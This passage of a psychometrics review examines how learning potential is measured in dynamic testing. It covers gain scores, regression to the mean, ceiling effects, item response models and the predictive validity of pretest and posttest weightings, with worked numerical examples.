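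The result can also depend on how the tester calculates learning potential. In *Comparison of computational methods for the evaluation of learning potential in schizophrenia*, Fiszdon and Johannesen (2010) calculated several common measures from the scores of 43 patients who took one word-list test before and after training. The measures varied in how consistent they were on retesting and how closely they agreed with one another.

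### How large a gain one person needs

The cut-off of 15 cards is close to what a standard formula gives. The reliable change index, devised by the psychotherapy researchers Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax, is the smallest change that measurement error would rarely produce in someone whose true score had not changed. To calculate it, a tester multiplies the standard error of a gain by 1.96. If the test has the same standard deviation and reliability on both occasions, this comes to:

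1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

Boosman and colleagues found a standard deviation of 12.1 cards and a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last tests in the group without training. These figures give an index of 14.6, which rounds up to 15. But the correlation comes from only 28 patients, so the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.63 and 0.91, which would put the index between about 10 and 20 cards.

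Even on a reasonably reliable test, a score can have to change a lot before the change counts as reliable. Steverson, Marsden and Blake (2024), in *The reliability, validity and clinical utility of the Clinical Outcomes in Routine Evaluation*, calculated the index for a ten-question measure of distress in stroke patients. The measure has a reliability of 0.80, and a patient's score has to change by 9 points out of a maximum of 40. This is nearly a quarter of the maximum score, as on the card test.

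The index is set so that only 5% of people whose true scores stayed the same would show a change larger than the index, whether a gain or a loss. Steverson and colleagues describe such a change as 95% likely to be real, which is a common misreading. The share of these changes that are real also depends on how many people truly changed, and if nobody did, all of them are errors.

On the 30-item test, the index is 6.2 items, so a child has to gain at least 7 items before a tester can be confident that the child improved. If we again assume that the lesson raises scores by 4 items on average and that gains follow a normal distribution, about 96% of the children truly improve. Only about 28% show gains larger than the index, so most of the children with smaller gains did learn something.

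Only about 43% of the children who pass would pass again if they repeated the whole procedure from the same starting point. That is better than the 28% expected by chance, but a school could not sensibly base a child's placement on it.

The index also applies the same cut-off to low and high scorers, although regression makes it much easier for low scorers to pass. If the lesson taught nothing, about 8% of children who started 10 items below the average would still gain more than 6.2 items, compared with about 0.3% of those who started 10 items above it. A tester could correct for this by comparing each child's posttest with the score that regression predicts.

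### Comparison groups and second pretests

An untrained comparison group is the most dependable way to remove regression from a group's average gain. The school with 100 low scorers could randomly choose 50 to have the lesson, then retest all 100. Regression would raise the average score of both halves by about 1.8 items, and any difference between their average gains would come from the lesson or from chance. But the school could not learn from this comparison which children in the trained half had been unlucky on the pretest.

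The comparison also depends on forming the two groups at random. Suppose a programme gives the lesson to children who scored 15 at a school where the average is 10, and compares them with untaught children who scored 15 at a school where the average is 20. With the same spread and reliability as before, the average true score is 14 in the first group and 16 in the second. Without any lesson, the first group would fall by 1 item on a retest and the second would rise by 1, so the comparison would underestimate the lesson's effect by 2 items. Cronbach and Furby describe a statistical adjustment that moves each child's pretest score towards the average of the child's own group. But they call it "no more than a palliative", because the groups may also differ in unmeasured ways.

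When researchers have no comparison group, *Regression to the Mean in Pre–Post Testing* suggests shuffling each student's two scores. A computer randomly decides which of the two to treat as the student's pretest, then recalculates the gains of the low scorers. Repeating this many times shows how large their average gain would be if the order of the tests made no difference. Like a comparison group, this method helps researchers interpret a group's average gain but not any one student's gain.

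Another remedy is to give two pretests, using the first to select children and the second to measure their gains. Children who score 10 items below average on the first pretest will average 8 below on the second and 7 below on the posttest. Their gain from the second pretest to the posttest is therefore 1 item more than average. This extra gain is real, because the 2 items of regression have already appeared between the two pretests.

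A second pretest takes time, though, and gives children practice. It also doesn't remove bad luck that lasts through both pretests, such as a week of poor sleep. If the tester then selects the children with the largest gains measured from the second pretest, errors on that test will inflate some of their gains in the same way. Averaging the two pretests would reduce the regression effect, because the average would have a reliability of 0.89. A child whose average was 10 items below the mean would still gain about 1.1 items through regression.

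### Lord's estimate of true gain

In *The Measurement of Growth*, the psychometrician Frederic Lord (1956) proposed estimating each person's true gain instead of using the observed gain, and derived a formula that predicts it from the pretest and posttest together. In the 30-item example, the formula reduces to the average gain plus the reliability of the gain, one third, times the difference between the child's gain and the average. If the average gain is 4 items, a child who appears to gain 7 gets an estimate of 5, and a child who appears to gain 12 gets an estimate of 6.7.

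For the child who appears to gain 12 items, 5.3 of those items are probably error, half because the pretest score was too low by chance and half because the posttest score was too high by chance. On another posttest, the child would probably score about 2.7 items lower without having forgotten anything.

Lord's formula uses the posttest to improve the estimate of a child's true pretest score, for reasons Cronbach and Furby explain. Suppose two children score 10 items below the average on the pretest. One then reaches the posttest average, and the other finishes 14 items below it. The first child was probably unluckier on the pretest than the second. On the assumptions of the example, the best estimates of their true pretest scores are about 6 items below the average for the first child and about 10 for the second.

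Lord's estimates are more accurate than raw gains. In the example, they are accurate to within about 3.6 items, and raw gains to within about 6.2. But when both tests have the same spread and reliability, the formula moves every child's gain towards the average gain by the same proportion. The children therefore stay in the same order, and a tester looking for the best learners will choose the same children with either measure.

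Lord's formula can change the order when the tests differ. With the narrow pretest described earlier, the best weights are about 0.79 for the posttest and −0.43 for the pretest. The pretest counts for much less than in a raw gain, where the weights are 1 and −1.

Lord's estimate also most understates the gains of the children whom a dynamic test is most meant to find. In the 30-item example, children who truly gain 10 items will get an average estimate of only 6, because such gains are rare and the formula attributes much of each one to luck. Cronbach and Furby improved the estimate by adding other information from before and after the lesson, such as scores on related tests. This requires larger samples, because there are more weights to estimate. It also requires reliability figures that apply to the child's group.

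### Residual gain

Residual gain adjusts for the pretest score by comparing people who started at the same level. Lord argued for holding the starting score constant in *Elementary Models for Measuring Change* (1962), using body weight as an example. Researchers who want to know what is associated with weight gain should compare people of the same initial weight. Otherwise, some things may seem related to weight gain only because they are related to initial weight.

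To calculate residual gain, a tester predicts each posttest score from the pretest and subtracts the prediction from the actual score. In the 30-item example, a girl who goes from 5 to 12 has a raw gain of 7, but her predicted score is 12, so her residual gain is 0. A boy who goes from 25 to 28 has a raw gain of only 3, but his predicted score is 26, so his residual gain is 2.

Residual gain has no correlation with the observed pretest score, but it still contains pretest error. If the girl misses 2 pretest items through carelessness, her predicted posttest score falls by 1.4 items and her residual gain rises by the same amount. In the example, residual gain has a reliability of 0.42, compared with 0.33 for the raw gain. It also correlates at about 0.22 with true pretest scores, because children whose true pretest score is higher than their observed one tend to score above the prediction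 on the posttest. A high residual gain therefore partly reflects ability the child already had.

Cronbach and Furby warn against treating residual gain as a corrected measure of how much someone improved, because the part it removes usually "includes some genuine and important change". A child who started 10 items below the average typically gains 3 extra items, one of which is real improvement, and residual gain removes all 3. If a lesson helped every low scorer a great deal, their predicted gains would rise to match, and their residual gains would be close to zero.

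They still preferred residual gain to raw gain for finding people who learned unusually well, because raw gain gives low scorers a spurious advantage. They recommended basing the prediction on everything known about the person beforehand. This helps when an unexpectedly large gain arises because the person started with some useful ability that the pretest missed. It helps less with the kinds of luck they warned about. The posttest score may have been too high, or the person may have happened to try a tactic that worked or had a run of lucky answers.

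## Ceilings, floors and the unit in which gains are counted

Residual gain and Lord's estimate both assume that the posttest can measure whatever a child has learned. But a child who scores 28 out of 30 on the pretest can gain at most 2 items, however good the lesson is. When many children score at or near the maximum, the test has a ceiling effect.

The most extreme ceiling effect occurs when everyone reaches the maximum score. *A participatory fall-prevention education program (APREAL) for older inpatients* (2026) describes a knowledge test with a maximum score of 8. The trained patients averaged 5.63 (SD 2.21) before the programme, and all of them scored 8 afterwards. Each patient's gain was therefore 8 minus the pretest score, so the gains add no information to the pretest scores. A patient who went from 7 to 8 may have learned only one fact or many more than the test could measure.

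A ceiling shrinks the spread of posttest scores, and this can make gains less reliable. In the earlier example with a narrow pretest, the posttest had a standard deviation of 5 and the gain had a reliability of 0.76. If half the children reach the maximum, the posttest's standard deviation falls to about 2.9 and the reliability of the gain to about 0.63. (These figures assume that scores would follow a normal distribution if the test had no upper limit.)

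A ceiling can also make gain scores more reliable while making them a worse measure of learning. In the 30-item example, where both tests have a standard deviation of 5, the reliability of the gain rises from 0.33 to 0.55 if half the children reach the maximum. But the gains then correlate at −0.81 with the pretest, compared with −0.39 before, so they mostly reflect how low each child's pretest score was. The share of their variation that reflects true learning falls from 33% to 18%.

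A common rule is that a test has a ceiling effect if more than 15% of people get the highest score. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* (2026) applies this rule to hospital patients. Short tests given after teaching can easily exceed this threshold. In *Evaluation of a Structured Educational Program for Community Pharmacists' Knowledge* (2026), 82% of the trained pharmacists got the top score of 3 on oral diabetes medication, and the rest scored 2. A ceiling can also distort the standardized effect size, which divides a difference between averages by the spread of scores. The ceiling reduces the difference, but it may reduce the spread even more and make the teaching look more effective than it was.

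Some testers deal with the ceiling by setting high scorers aside. In the card-sorting study by Watzke and colleagues, this removed 18 of the 41 patients, so the test gave no estimate of learning potential for almost half of them. Writing harder items is a better solution. Earlier dynamic tests of analogies were too easy for gifted children, and *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items* describes a more difficult one built for them.

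### Floors and beginners

A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of a test. Two children who cannot read yet will both score 0 on a reading test, even if one knows most of the letter sounds and the other knows none. Counting the prompts each child needs in a dynamic test can still distinguish them, because the first will probably need fewer. This is one of the main arguments for using dynamic tests with beginners, and studies of early reading have relied heavily on it.

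The argument supports counting prompts or using assisted scores more than it supports gain scores. If everyone starts at 0, the gain equals the posttest score. If the posttest also has no easy items, a child can learn a good deal and still have a gain score of 0.

On a multiple-choice test, the floor is above zero. A child who guesses on 30 items with four options each will get 7.5 right on average, and a score anywhere from 3 to 12 would be unremarkable. A rise from 5 to 10 on such a test may therefore involve no learning.

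### Percentage points and log-odds

Even on a test without ceiling or floor effects, equal gains in items may not represent equal amounts of learning. If one learner goes from 50% correct to 60% and another goes from 90% to 95%, the first gains twice as many percentage points. But the second eliminates half of their errors, while the first eliminates only a fifth.

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. The first learner's odds rise from 1 to 1.5, and the second's from 9 to 19. Psychometricians often use the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds. On this scale the first learner gained 0.41 and the second 0.75, so the order is reversed.

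The log-odds scale comes from the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory. In this model, a person's log-odds of solving an item equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. If ability rises by 1, the log-odds rise by 1 on every item, but the percentage correct rises by an amount that depends on where the person started.

In a study of 252 Dutch schoolchildren reported in *Puzzling with potential* (Stevenson, 2012), an average child's chance of solving an average analogy rose from 6% to 33% after training, a gain of about 2.06 on the log-odds scale. The same gain would take a child from 50% to 89%, or from 90% to almost 99%. Equal gains in log-odds would thus be gains of 27, 39 and 9 percentage points.

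A researcher could stretch the upper end of the log-odds ability scale, adjust the model's curves to match, and predict exactly the same answers, so log-odds are not a natural unit of learning. If two scales rank people's gains differently, the test answers alone can't show which scale is right. Comparisons are safest between people with the same pretest score, because their gains will be in the same order on any scale where more correct answers mean more ability.

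### Two popular corrections

Many researchers use simpler formulas to make gains comparable. Normalised gain, introduced by Richard Hake, divides the gain by the largest gain the learner could have made:

(post − pre) / (max − pre)

Kozulin and Garb proposed another formula in 2002. As *Dynamic Assessment in L2 Settings* (2025) recounts, they tested 23 low-performing students of English, taught them strategies for understanding a text, and tested them again. Their learning potential score, which is now widely used to classify language students, is:

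(2 × post − pre) / max

If one learner goes from 10 to 20 on a 30-item test and another goes from 28 to 29, both have a normalised gain of 0.5 and a learning potential score of 1.0. The table shows what happens if their posttest scores change by one item. Its last column treats all items as equally difficult.

| Pretest and posttest | Raw gain | Normalised gain | Kozulin and Garb's score | Log-odds gain |
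|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| 10 to 21 | 11 | 0.55 | 1.07 | 1.54 |
| 28 to 28 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 28 to 29 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 28 to 30 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.07 | No finite value |

Normalised gain measures the share of a learner's errors that is eliminated. The first learner went from 20 errors to 10 and the second from 2 to 1, so both gain 0.5. This is a reasonable measure, but near the ceiling it depends on very few items. One lucky answer would raise the second learner's gain to 1 and one careless answer would lower it to 0, while either would change the first learner's gain by only 0.05. A learner whose score falls from 28 to 26 gets −1, and for a perfect pretest the formula divides by zero.

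Kozulin and Garb's score is much steadier, because an extra item on the posttest always adds 0.07 and an extra item on the pretest always subtracts 0.03. But the score is the sum of the posttest and the raw gain, divided by the maximum, so it rises with a high final result as well as with improvement. Someone who gets 30 both times scores 1.0, the same as the learner who went from 10 to 20. In the 30-item example with a pretest–posttest correlation of 0.70, the score correlates at 0.88 with the posttest.

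The score also doesn't remove the ceiling. A learner who starts at 28 can reach at most 1.07, while one who starts at 10 can reach 1.67. The score ranks people exactly as the posttest minus half the pretest would, an alternative weighting that Cronbach and Furby mentioned. A fixed formula has the same weakness as the raw gain unless someone shows that its weights predict a criterion well.

Other researchers use the name "learning potential score" for different calculations. *Learning Potential as a Dynamic Component of Academic Intelligence* divides the score with prompts by the maximum, which would give 0.67 for a learner who reaches 20 with help and 0.97 for one who reaches 29. Poehner and Lantolf (2013), in *Bringing the ZPD into the equation*, base their score on the gain from unaided to aided performance and interpret the score as a sign of how much more teaching the learner is likely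 to need. *EEG-Based Characterization of Learning Potential-Related Neural Representations via Dynamic Assessment Tasks* (2026) combines starting level and the help a person needed in its score, and states that the score is not a pure measure of learning capacity.

A more recent proposal creates a new problem at the floor. In *Comparing the Weighted Gain Score and a Rasch-Based Approach*, Aliyev, Backhaus and colleagues (2026) multiply the raw gain by the pretest score and divide by a constant. A student who starts at zero therefore gets a gain of zero even after learning everything. The weighted gains correlated at 0.93 with Rasch-based gains among 170 medical students, and at 0.92 in a simulation. In the simulation, every answer had a 50% chance of being right on both tests, so the simulated students did not differ in ability or learn anything. The second correlation shows only that the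 two methods respond similarly to the same random scores.

### Estimating ability and change together

Item response models work from answers to individual items instead of adjusting total scores. Embretson (1991), in *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change*, extended the Rasch model to repeated tests. On the pretest, the log-odds of a correct answer are:

initial ability − item difficulty

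After teaching, they are:

initial ability + modifiability − item difficulty

Modifiability is the change in a person's ability, measured in log-odds. A third test would add a second modifiability. The model estimates these quantities for each person, along with the difficulty of each item.

Embretson (1992), in *Measuring and Validating Cognitive Modifiability as an Ability*, used the model with 582 United States Air Force recruits, who had to work out what a flat pattern would look like when folded. After the pretest, they spent about ten minutes on problems with wooden cutouts of cubes with hinged sides. They took a second test, had brief training in strategy, and took a third. Three randomly formed groups took the three test forms in different orders, so that each item appeared both before and after teaching. Without this rotation, higher scores on the later tests could have come from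 easier items rather than improvement.

The main advantage of Embretson's model is that it allows for the changing value of an item. Under the model, two people with the same modifiability should show different raw gains if they started at different levels. The model can also explain the odd result, from the reliability formula, that gains are most reliable when pretest and posttest correlate weakly. A weak correlation might suggest that the tests measure different things, and in this model they do, because the posttest reflects modifiability as well as initial ability.

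Item response models also show how the precision of a gain varies with the starting score. If all 30 items are equally difficult, the learner who goes from 10 to 20 has a log-odds gain of 1.39 with a standard error of about 0.55, which is good evidence of improvement. The learner who goes from 28 to 29 has a gain of 0.73 with a standard error of about 1.25, which is compatible with no improvement or a large one. Normalised gain is 0.5 for both learners, so it doesn't show this difference in precision.

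Despite its complexity, the model ranks people much as raw gain does. Embretson reports a correlation of 0.953 between modifiability and raw gain, and doubts that modifiability would predict much better than pretest and posttest scores when everyone takes the same items. The model removes only part of the spurious negative correlation between starting level and change, because it corrects for the scale but not for luck on the pretest.

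### Stevenson's study of analogies

Stevenson used Embretson's model to study how much children aged five to nine differed in their response to training. The children completed 20 picture puzzles by dragging animals into an empty box, so they could not score well by choosing from ready-made answers. They then had two training sessions, with either graduated prompts or feedback on whether each answer was right, followed by a posttest with equivalent puzzles.

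Their modifiabilities had a standard deviation of 1.5, nearly three-quarters of the average gain. For the learning rates that Lee and colleagues estimated from practice attempts, the standard deviation was only a little over a quarter of the average. This suggests that children may differ more in how they respond to a lesson than in how they respond to practice, which would make gain scores more useful.

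Stevenson's test scores are consistent with this. Both tests had an internal consistency (how well the items agree with one another) of about 0.90, and they correlated at 0.65. If their scores were equally spread out, the raw gain's reliability was about 0.73, compared with 0.33 in the 30-item example. The 0.73 estimate is probably too high, because internal consistency doesn't account for luck that affects a whole session, such as a bad night's sleep.

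The model also assumes that item difficulties stay the same from pretest to posttest once the change in ability is accounted for. Stevenson checked this by letting the difficulties differ between the two tests. The fit improved, but the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.97, so the assumption was close enough. It looks weaker in Embretson's study, where some items could be solved without mentally folding the pattern, and these became easier relative to the others after training. Embretson took this as evidence that the recruits had changed their strategies. If teaching changes how people solve the items, a single number for the change in ability cannot fully describe what they learned. Federiakin, Zlatkin-Troitschanskaia and Walstad (2024), in *Estimating the dimensionality of learning*, question the more general assumption that learning has the same dimensions as the ability it changes.

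### When a test has no hard items

An item response model can't recover information that the items didn't provide. If a person solves every item, the answers show only that their ability is probably well above the difficulty of the hardest one. The usual estimate of ability is then infinite, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely. Zero scores cause the same problem in the other direction. Embretson had to exclude 78 of the 582 recruits from the analysis of accuracy because they had a zero or perfect score on at least one test.

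Some versions of the model avoid infinite estimates by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution. A perfect scorer then gets a finite ability estimate, but its size depends on that assumption and on the other people in the sample. If two children solve every posttest item, the posttest can't show which of them can now do more. Any difference between their estimated gains comes from their pretest answers.

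Adaptive tests are a more promising remedy. *Integrating Curriculum-Based Dynamic Assessment in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Navarro, Mourgues-Codern and colleagues, 2018) describes a reading test for Chilean pupils that combines graduated prompts with items chosen by computer. After each answer, the computer updates its estimate of the pupil's level and picks the item that should improve the estimate most. Strong readers soon get hard items and beginners get easy ones. Embretson expected adaptive tests to improve estimates of modifiability most at the extremes. These tests still need a large stock of items whose difficulty researchers have already measured, and the computer cannot give a strong reader an item harder than the hardest in the stock.

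### Telling a ceiling from regression to the mean

High scorers may show small gains because the test has a ceiling, because their scores regressed to the mean, or because they learned less. Harder items reduce a ceiling effect, and a second pretest before the lesson reveals regression, but neither addresses both problems.

In the 30-item example, children who start at 25 appear to gain 3 items less than average, and a second pretest would show that 2 of those items are due to regression to the mean. The ceiling would lower their average gain by only about another quarter of an item, because few of them would have scored above 30 on a longer test.

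For children who start at 28, the ceiling lowers the measured gain by about 0.7 items and regression to the mean lowers it by 2.6. They would appear to lose about half an item, although their true scores rose by 2.7. To measure how much of the reduction comes from the ceiling, a tester could add harder items to both tests and see whether the high scorers' gains grow relative to everyone else's.

A ceiling can reduce a gain to zero but cannot make a score fall, so if many of the highest scorers do worse on the posttest, good luck on the pretest is a more likely explanation than a ceiling.

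In Stevenson's study, children with lower initial ability improved more, with a correlation of −0.53 between ability and modifiability. Stevenson argued that a ceiling effect could not explain this, since 16% of the children failed even the easiest posttest item, and concluded that low-performing groups contain more children with untapped potential. The item difficulties do make a ceiling effect unlikely, but regression to the mean is harder to rule out because the study had no second pretest. The model allows for luck on individual items, but a child who was tired or distracted throughout the pretest would look like a low-ability child who then improved greatly.

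## Why a gain can predict poorly when assisted performance predicts well

Even a perfectly measured gain can predict later achievement poorly. A child who solves most of the problems before a lesson and nearly all of them afterwards has a small gain but will probably do well at school. Subtracting the pretest score removes ability that the child will still have when taking the later achievement test.

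### The correlation between a gain and a criterion

The covariance of a gain with a criterion is the posttest's covariance with the criterion minus the pretest's. If ryc and rxc are the correlations of the posttest and pretest with the criterion, the gain's correlation with the criterion is:

(sy·ryc − sx·rxc) / standard deviation of the gain

If the pretest and posttest have equal standard deviations, the numerator of the gain's correlation with later achievement depends only on how much better the posttest predicts achievement than the pretest does. Two tests that each correlate at 0.80 with later achievement would then yield a gain that doesn't correlate with it.

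Suppose the children in the 30-item example take an achievement test a year after the lesson. As before, pretest and posttest both have a standard deviation of 5 items and correlate at 0.70, so the gains have a standard deviation of 3.87. The pretest correlates at 0.50 with achievement and the posttest at 0.60. The gain's correlation with achievement is (5 × 0.60 − 5 × 0.50) / 3.87, or only 0.13.

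Residual gain predicts achievement better because it subtracts only 0.70 times the pretest score. Its correlation with achievement is (5 × 0.60 − 0.70 × 5 × 0.50) / 3.57, or 0.35.

A tester can also use both tests in a regression, which finds the weights that predict achievement best. The share of the variance in achievement that the two tests explain together is:

(rxc² + ryc² − 2·rxy·rxc·ryc) / (1 − rxy²)

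In the example this is (0.25 + 0.36 − 0.42) / 0.51, or 37%.

| Predictor of achievement | Correlation with achievement | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest | 0.50 | 25% |
| Posttest | 0.60 | 36% |
| Raw gain | 0.13 | 2% |
| Residual gain | 0.35 | 12% |
| Pretest and posttest | 0.61 | 37% |
| Pretest and raw gain | 0.61 | 37% |

Adding the posttest to the pretest raises the explained variance from 25% to 37%. This increase of 12 percentage points equals the squared correlation between residual gain and the outcome, because residual gain is the part of the posttest that the pretest does not predict. Raw gain alone explains only 2%, so judging the dynamic test by that figure would make it seem useless.

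A prediction from the raw gain alone ranks the girl who went from 5 to 12 items above the boy who went from 25 to 28, because she gained 7 items and he gained 3. If the achievement test has a standard deviation of 10 points, this prediction puts her 1 point above the average and him slightly below it. The regression on both tests predicts that she will score 10 points below the average and he will score 12 above it.

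Measurement error explains only part of this failure. In the example, raw gains have a reliability of 0.33. Even a perfect measure of those gains would correlate at only 0.22 with achievement, compared with 0.67 for a perfect measure of posttest ability.

There is also a psychological reason to expect gains to predict poorly. Cronbach and Furby discuss Edwin Fleishman's studies of people practising physical coordination tasks. Cognitive ability correlated with scores on the first few trials, but much less with later scores. By the formula above, if the correlation falls and the spread of scores doesn't rise much, cognitive ability must correlate negatively with the gain between the stages. Many readers instead concluded that cognitive ability mattered less in the later stage. Cronbach and Furby suggest that the brighter people had already worked out what they could by thinking, while the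 others still had some of it to work out.

A child who discovers the rule of a puzzle halfway through the pretest has less to gain from the lesson, although discovering it unaided is probably a sign that the child will do well at school.

### Adding the gain or adding the posttest

To find out whether a dynamic test has incremental validity, researchers often enter the pretest into a regression, add the gain, and report how much the prediction improves. Adding the posttest instead of the gain would improve the prediction by exactly the same amount.

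Every prediction from the pretest and posttest has the form:

a + b × pretest + d × posttest

Since the posttest equals the pretest plus the gain, this is the same as:

a + (b + d) × pretest + d × gain

The pretest and gain can produce any prediction that the pretest and posttest can, and vice versa. The best prediction for each child is therefore the same from either pair, and so is the explained variance. The gain also has the same weight, d, that the posttest had in its pair, with the same standard error and statistical significance.

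In the example, the best prediction adds 0.98 achievement points for each posttest item and 0.31 for each pretest item. Rewritten in terms of the gain, the same prediction adds 0.98 points for each item gained and 1.29 for each pretest item. Both versions give the girl a predicted achievement score 10 points below the average. When the gain is the only predictor, its weight is 0.33, because children with low pretest scores tend to gain more and achieve less. Comparing children with the same pretest score removes that effect.

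MRC CBU's statistical note *What is the relationship between regressions involving variables A and B* uses hearing loss as an example. People's current age is the age at which they began to lose their hearing plus the time since then. In a regression on age at onset and duration, the weights are 1.17 for age at onset and 1.02 for duration. If current age replaces duration, it also gets a weight of 1.02, but the weight of age at onset falls to 0.15.

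Controlling for the later score instead of the earlier one can even reverse the apparent effect of change. McCormick and Bauer (2024), in *How Should We Model the Effect of "Change"*, predicted adolescents' verbal ability from the surface area of the prefrontal cortex, measured by brain scans on two occasions. When the regression included the earlier area, an increase in area had a positive weight of 0.51, which was not statistically significant. When it included the later area instead, the same increase had a significant negative weight of −1.61. Both regressions explained 5.7% of the variance and made identical predictions. Likewise, in the 30-item example, if the regression controlled for the posttest instead of the pretest, each extra item of gain would lower predicted achievement by 0.31 points.

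The equivalence extends to any weighted sum of the pretest and posttest with fixed weights, as long as the posttest's weight is not zero. Residual gain, Lord's estimate of true gain, and Kozulin and Garb's learning potential score would all improve on the pretest by the same 12 percentage points. Normalised gain would not, because its divisor differs from child to child. A count of hints would not either, because it contains information that is in neither test score.

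A study that finds that the gain improves prediction beyond the pretest therefore doesn't show that the gain predicts well by itself. In every row of the next table, the pretest and posttest have equal spreads and correlate at 0.70. Adding either the gain or the posttest to the pretest explains 12 percentage points more of the variance in achievement. The last column gives the best weight for the pretest when the posttest has a weight of 1.

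| Pretest's correlation with achievement | Posttest's correlation with achievement | Raw gain's correlation with achievement | Best weight for the pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The better the pretest predicts achievement, the worse the raw gain does alone, even though the added prediction stays the same.

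The equivalence holds only if the regression includes the pretest. Suppose a researcher controls for IQ instead, and IQ correlates at 0.60 with the pretest, the posttest and achievement. In the worked example, adding the posttest to IQ would explain another 9 percentage points of the variance in achievement, while adding the gain would explain fewer than 2. Two studies could then reach opposite conclusions about the same dynamic test because one used the posttest and the other used the gain.

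### How much weight the pretest should have

A raw gain gives the posttest a weight of 1 and the pretest a weight of −1. Cronbach and Furby wanted researchers to find the best weights from data, and argued that fixing them beforehand would "rule out possible discoveries". They also said that anyone who claims an arbitrary combination of scores measures a psychological trait has the burden of proof, and that analysing the two scores separately is usually more useful.

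Cronbach and Furby gave the example of an experiment on skin conductance, which rises under stress. The experimenter measures it at rest, under stress, and again under stress after giving a drug or a placebo. They preferred to enter the resting level as a separate variable rather than take the obvious approach of subtracting it from both stress measurements. If the resting level is unreliable, subtracting it in full adds its errors to both.

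In the 30-item example, the best weight for the pretest is 0.32, so the pretest score should be added to the posttest score. The weight is positive partly because the pretest helps average out luck on the posttest. If both tests were free of error, the best weight would be −0.15, still far from the −1 that a gain score uses.

When pretest and posttest scores have equal spreads, the gain score's weight of −1 on the pretest is best for predicting achievement only if the pretest correlates with achievement as strongly as the posttest does, but in the opposite direction. Children who did better on the pretest would then have to tend to do worse at school.

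A suppressor is a variable that improves a prediction when it is subtracted. Raeissi and Glasnapp (1983), in *Potential Predictive Validity Loss in Arbitrarily Weighted Psychological Construct Composites*, give the condition for the pretest to be a suppressor when all the correlations are positive and the posttest predicts better than the pretest. The correlation between pretest and posttest must be greater than rxc / ryc. In the worked example, rxc / ryc is 0.83 and the tests correlate at 0.70, so the pretest is not a suppressor.

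Suppression makes sense when the pretest mainly measures something that affects the posttest but not achievement. On a computerized puzzle test, skill with a mouse might raise both scores without helping a child at school. Subtracting part of the pretest score from the posttest score would remove some of that advantage. But pretests in learning-potential tests usually measure reasoning or reading, which do help at school. Raeissi and Glasnapp also say suppression is infrequent in practice.

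They use a test of whether children answer impulsively to show how a wrong fixed weight can weaken prediction. One score subtracts the children's accuracy from the time they take, and another adds the two. (The test counts errors, so the published formulas have the opposite signs.) If accuracy and time correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.40 with a criterion, the difference explains none of the variance in the criterion, while the sum explains 20%, the most any combination could.

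Fixed weights can also substantially reduce predictive power in real data. *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores* (Edwards, 1994) describes research that predicted job satisfaction from differences between the job people had and the job they wanted. Replacing several kinds of difference score with more flexible regressions on the two ratings nearly tripled the variance explained, on average. These differences are not learning gains. A more flexible regression also always fits the data at hand at least as well, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new people.

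The best argument for fixed weights is that weights estimated from small studies are imprecise. With 40 children, the 95% confidence interval for the pretest's weight in the worked example would run from about −0.4 to 1.1 achievement points per item, so a tester could not tell from the study whether to add or subtract the pretest. But a tester who wants a fixed weight can choose zero and use the posttest alone. In the example, the posttest explains 36% of the variance, compared with 2% for the raw gain.

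### When a simple gain is valid

Williams and Zimmerman objected that critics had again assumed equal spreads. Critics also usually assumed that the two tests predict the criterion about equally well, and together these assumptions necessarily make the gain's correlation with the criterion close to zero. If the posttest predicts better and also has a wider spread, the gain can predict well. In one of their examples, the pretest has a fifth of the posttest's spread, the two tests correlate at 0.50, and the pretest correlates with the criterion at 0.50 and the posttest at 0.70. The gain then correlates with the criterion at 0.65.

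This is a respectable figure, but the posttest alone correlates at 0.70, so subtracting the pretest has made the prediction slightly worse. Because pretest scores vary so little, the gain correlates with the posttest at 0.98. A gain can therefore be valid without predicting any better than the posttest alone.

Williams and Zimmerman also mention the opposite case, in which the pretest predicts better and has the wider spread. The correlation can again be strong, but it is negative, so children with larger gains do worse later. A ceiling on the posttest could produce this pattern.

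Subtracting the pretest score is worthwhile only if the gain predicts achievement better than the posttest does. If the two tests have equal spreads and correlate at 0.70, the pretest's correlation with achievement must be less than about 23% of the posttest's. For example, if the posttest's correlation with achievement is 0.60, the pretest's must be below 0.14.

Unequal spreads make the condition easier to meet. Suppose the pretest has half the posttest's spread, the tests still correlate at 0.70, and their correlations with achievement are 0.18 and 0.60. The gain then correlates with achievement at 0.69, and the best weight for the pretest is almost exactly −1. The simple gain predicts well here, but this requires a pretest that is closely related to the posttest and barely related to achievement.

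*Nonindependence of Parameters of the Validity and Reliability of Gain Scores* (Williams and Zimmerman, 1999) re-examines when gains can be both valid and reliable. Low reliability limits validity. For example, a gain with a reliability of 0.33 cannot correlate above 0.58 with any criterion unless its errors are related to that criterion. *Review of Issues About Classical Change Scores* (Gu, Emons and Sijtsma, 2018), a later defence of change scores, is mainly about reliability and precision, so it does not settle whether gains predict anything.

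Williams and Zimmerman made a limited claim about validity, as they had about reliability. They conceded that researchers had found few measures that correlate highly with differences between test scores, and argued only that such measures are algebraically possible.

### What a study needs to report

Readers can work out nearly everything in this dispute from five numbers: the standard deviations of the pretest and posttest, the correlation between them, and the correlation of each with the criterion. From these they can calculate how well the raw gain, residual gain and posttest each predict the criterion, how much the posttest adds to the pretest, and what weight on the pretest gives the best prediction. They also need the number of people tested to judge how precise the results are.

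Researchers who recommend the raw gain should also test whether a weight of −1 fits the data. Edwards describes a simple test that compares the variance explained by the gain alone with the variance explained by the two scores entered separately. If the separate scores explain significantly more, researchers can reject the simple gain. In the worked example, the gain explains 2% of the variance and the separate scores explain 37%, so a study of 30 children would normally be enough to reject the gain. Edwards adds that researchers should check for curved relationships, which no weighting of the two scores can capture.

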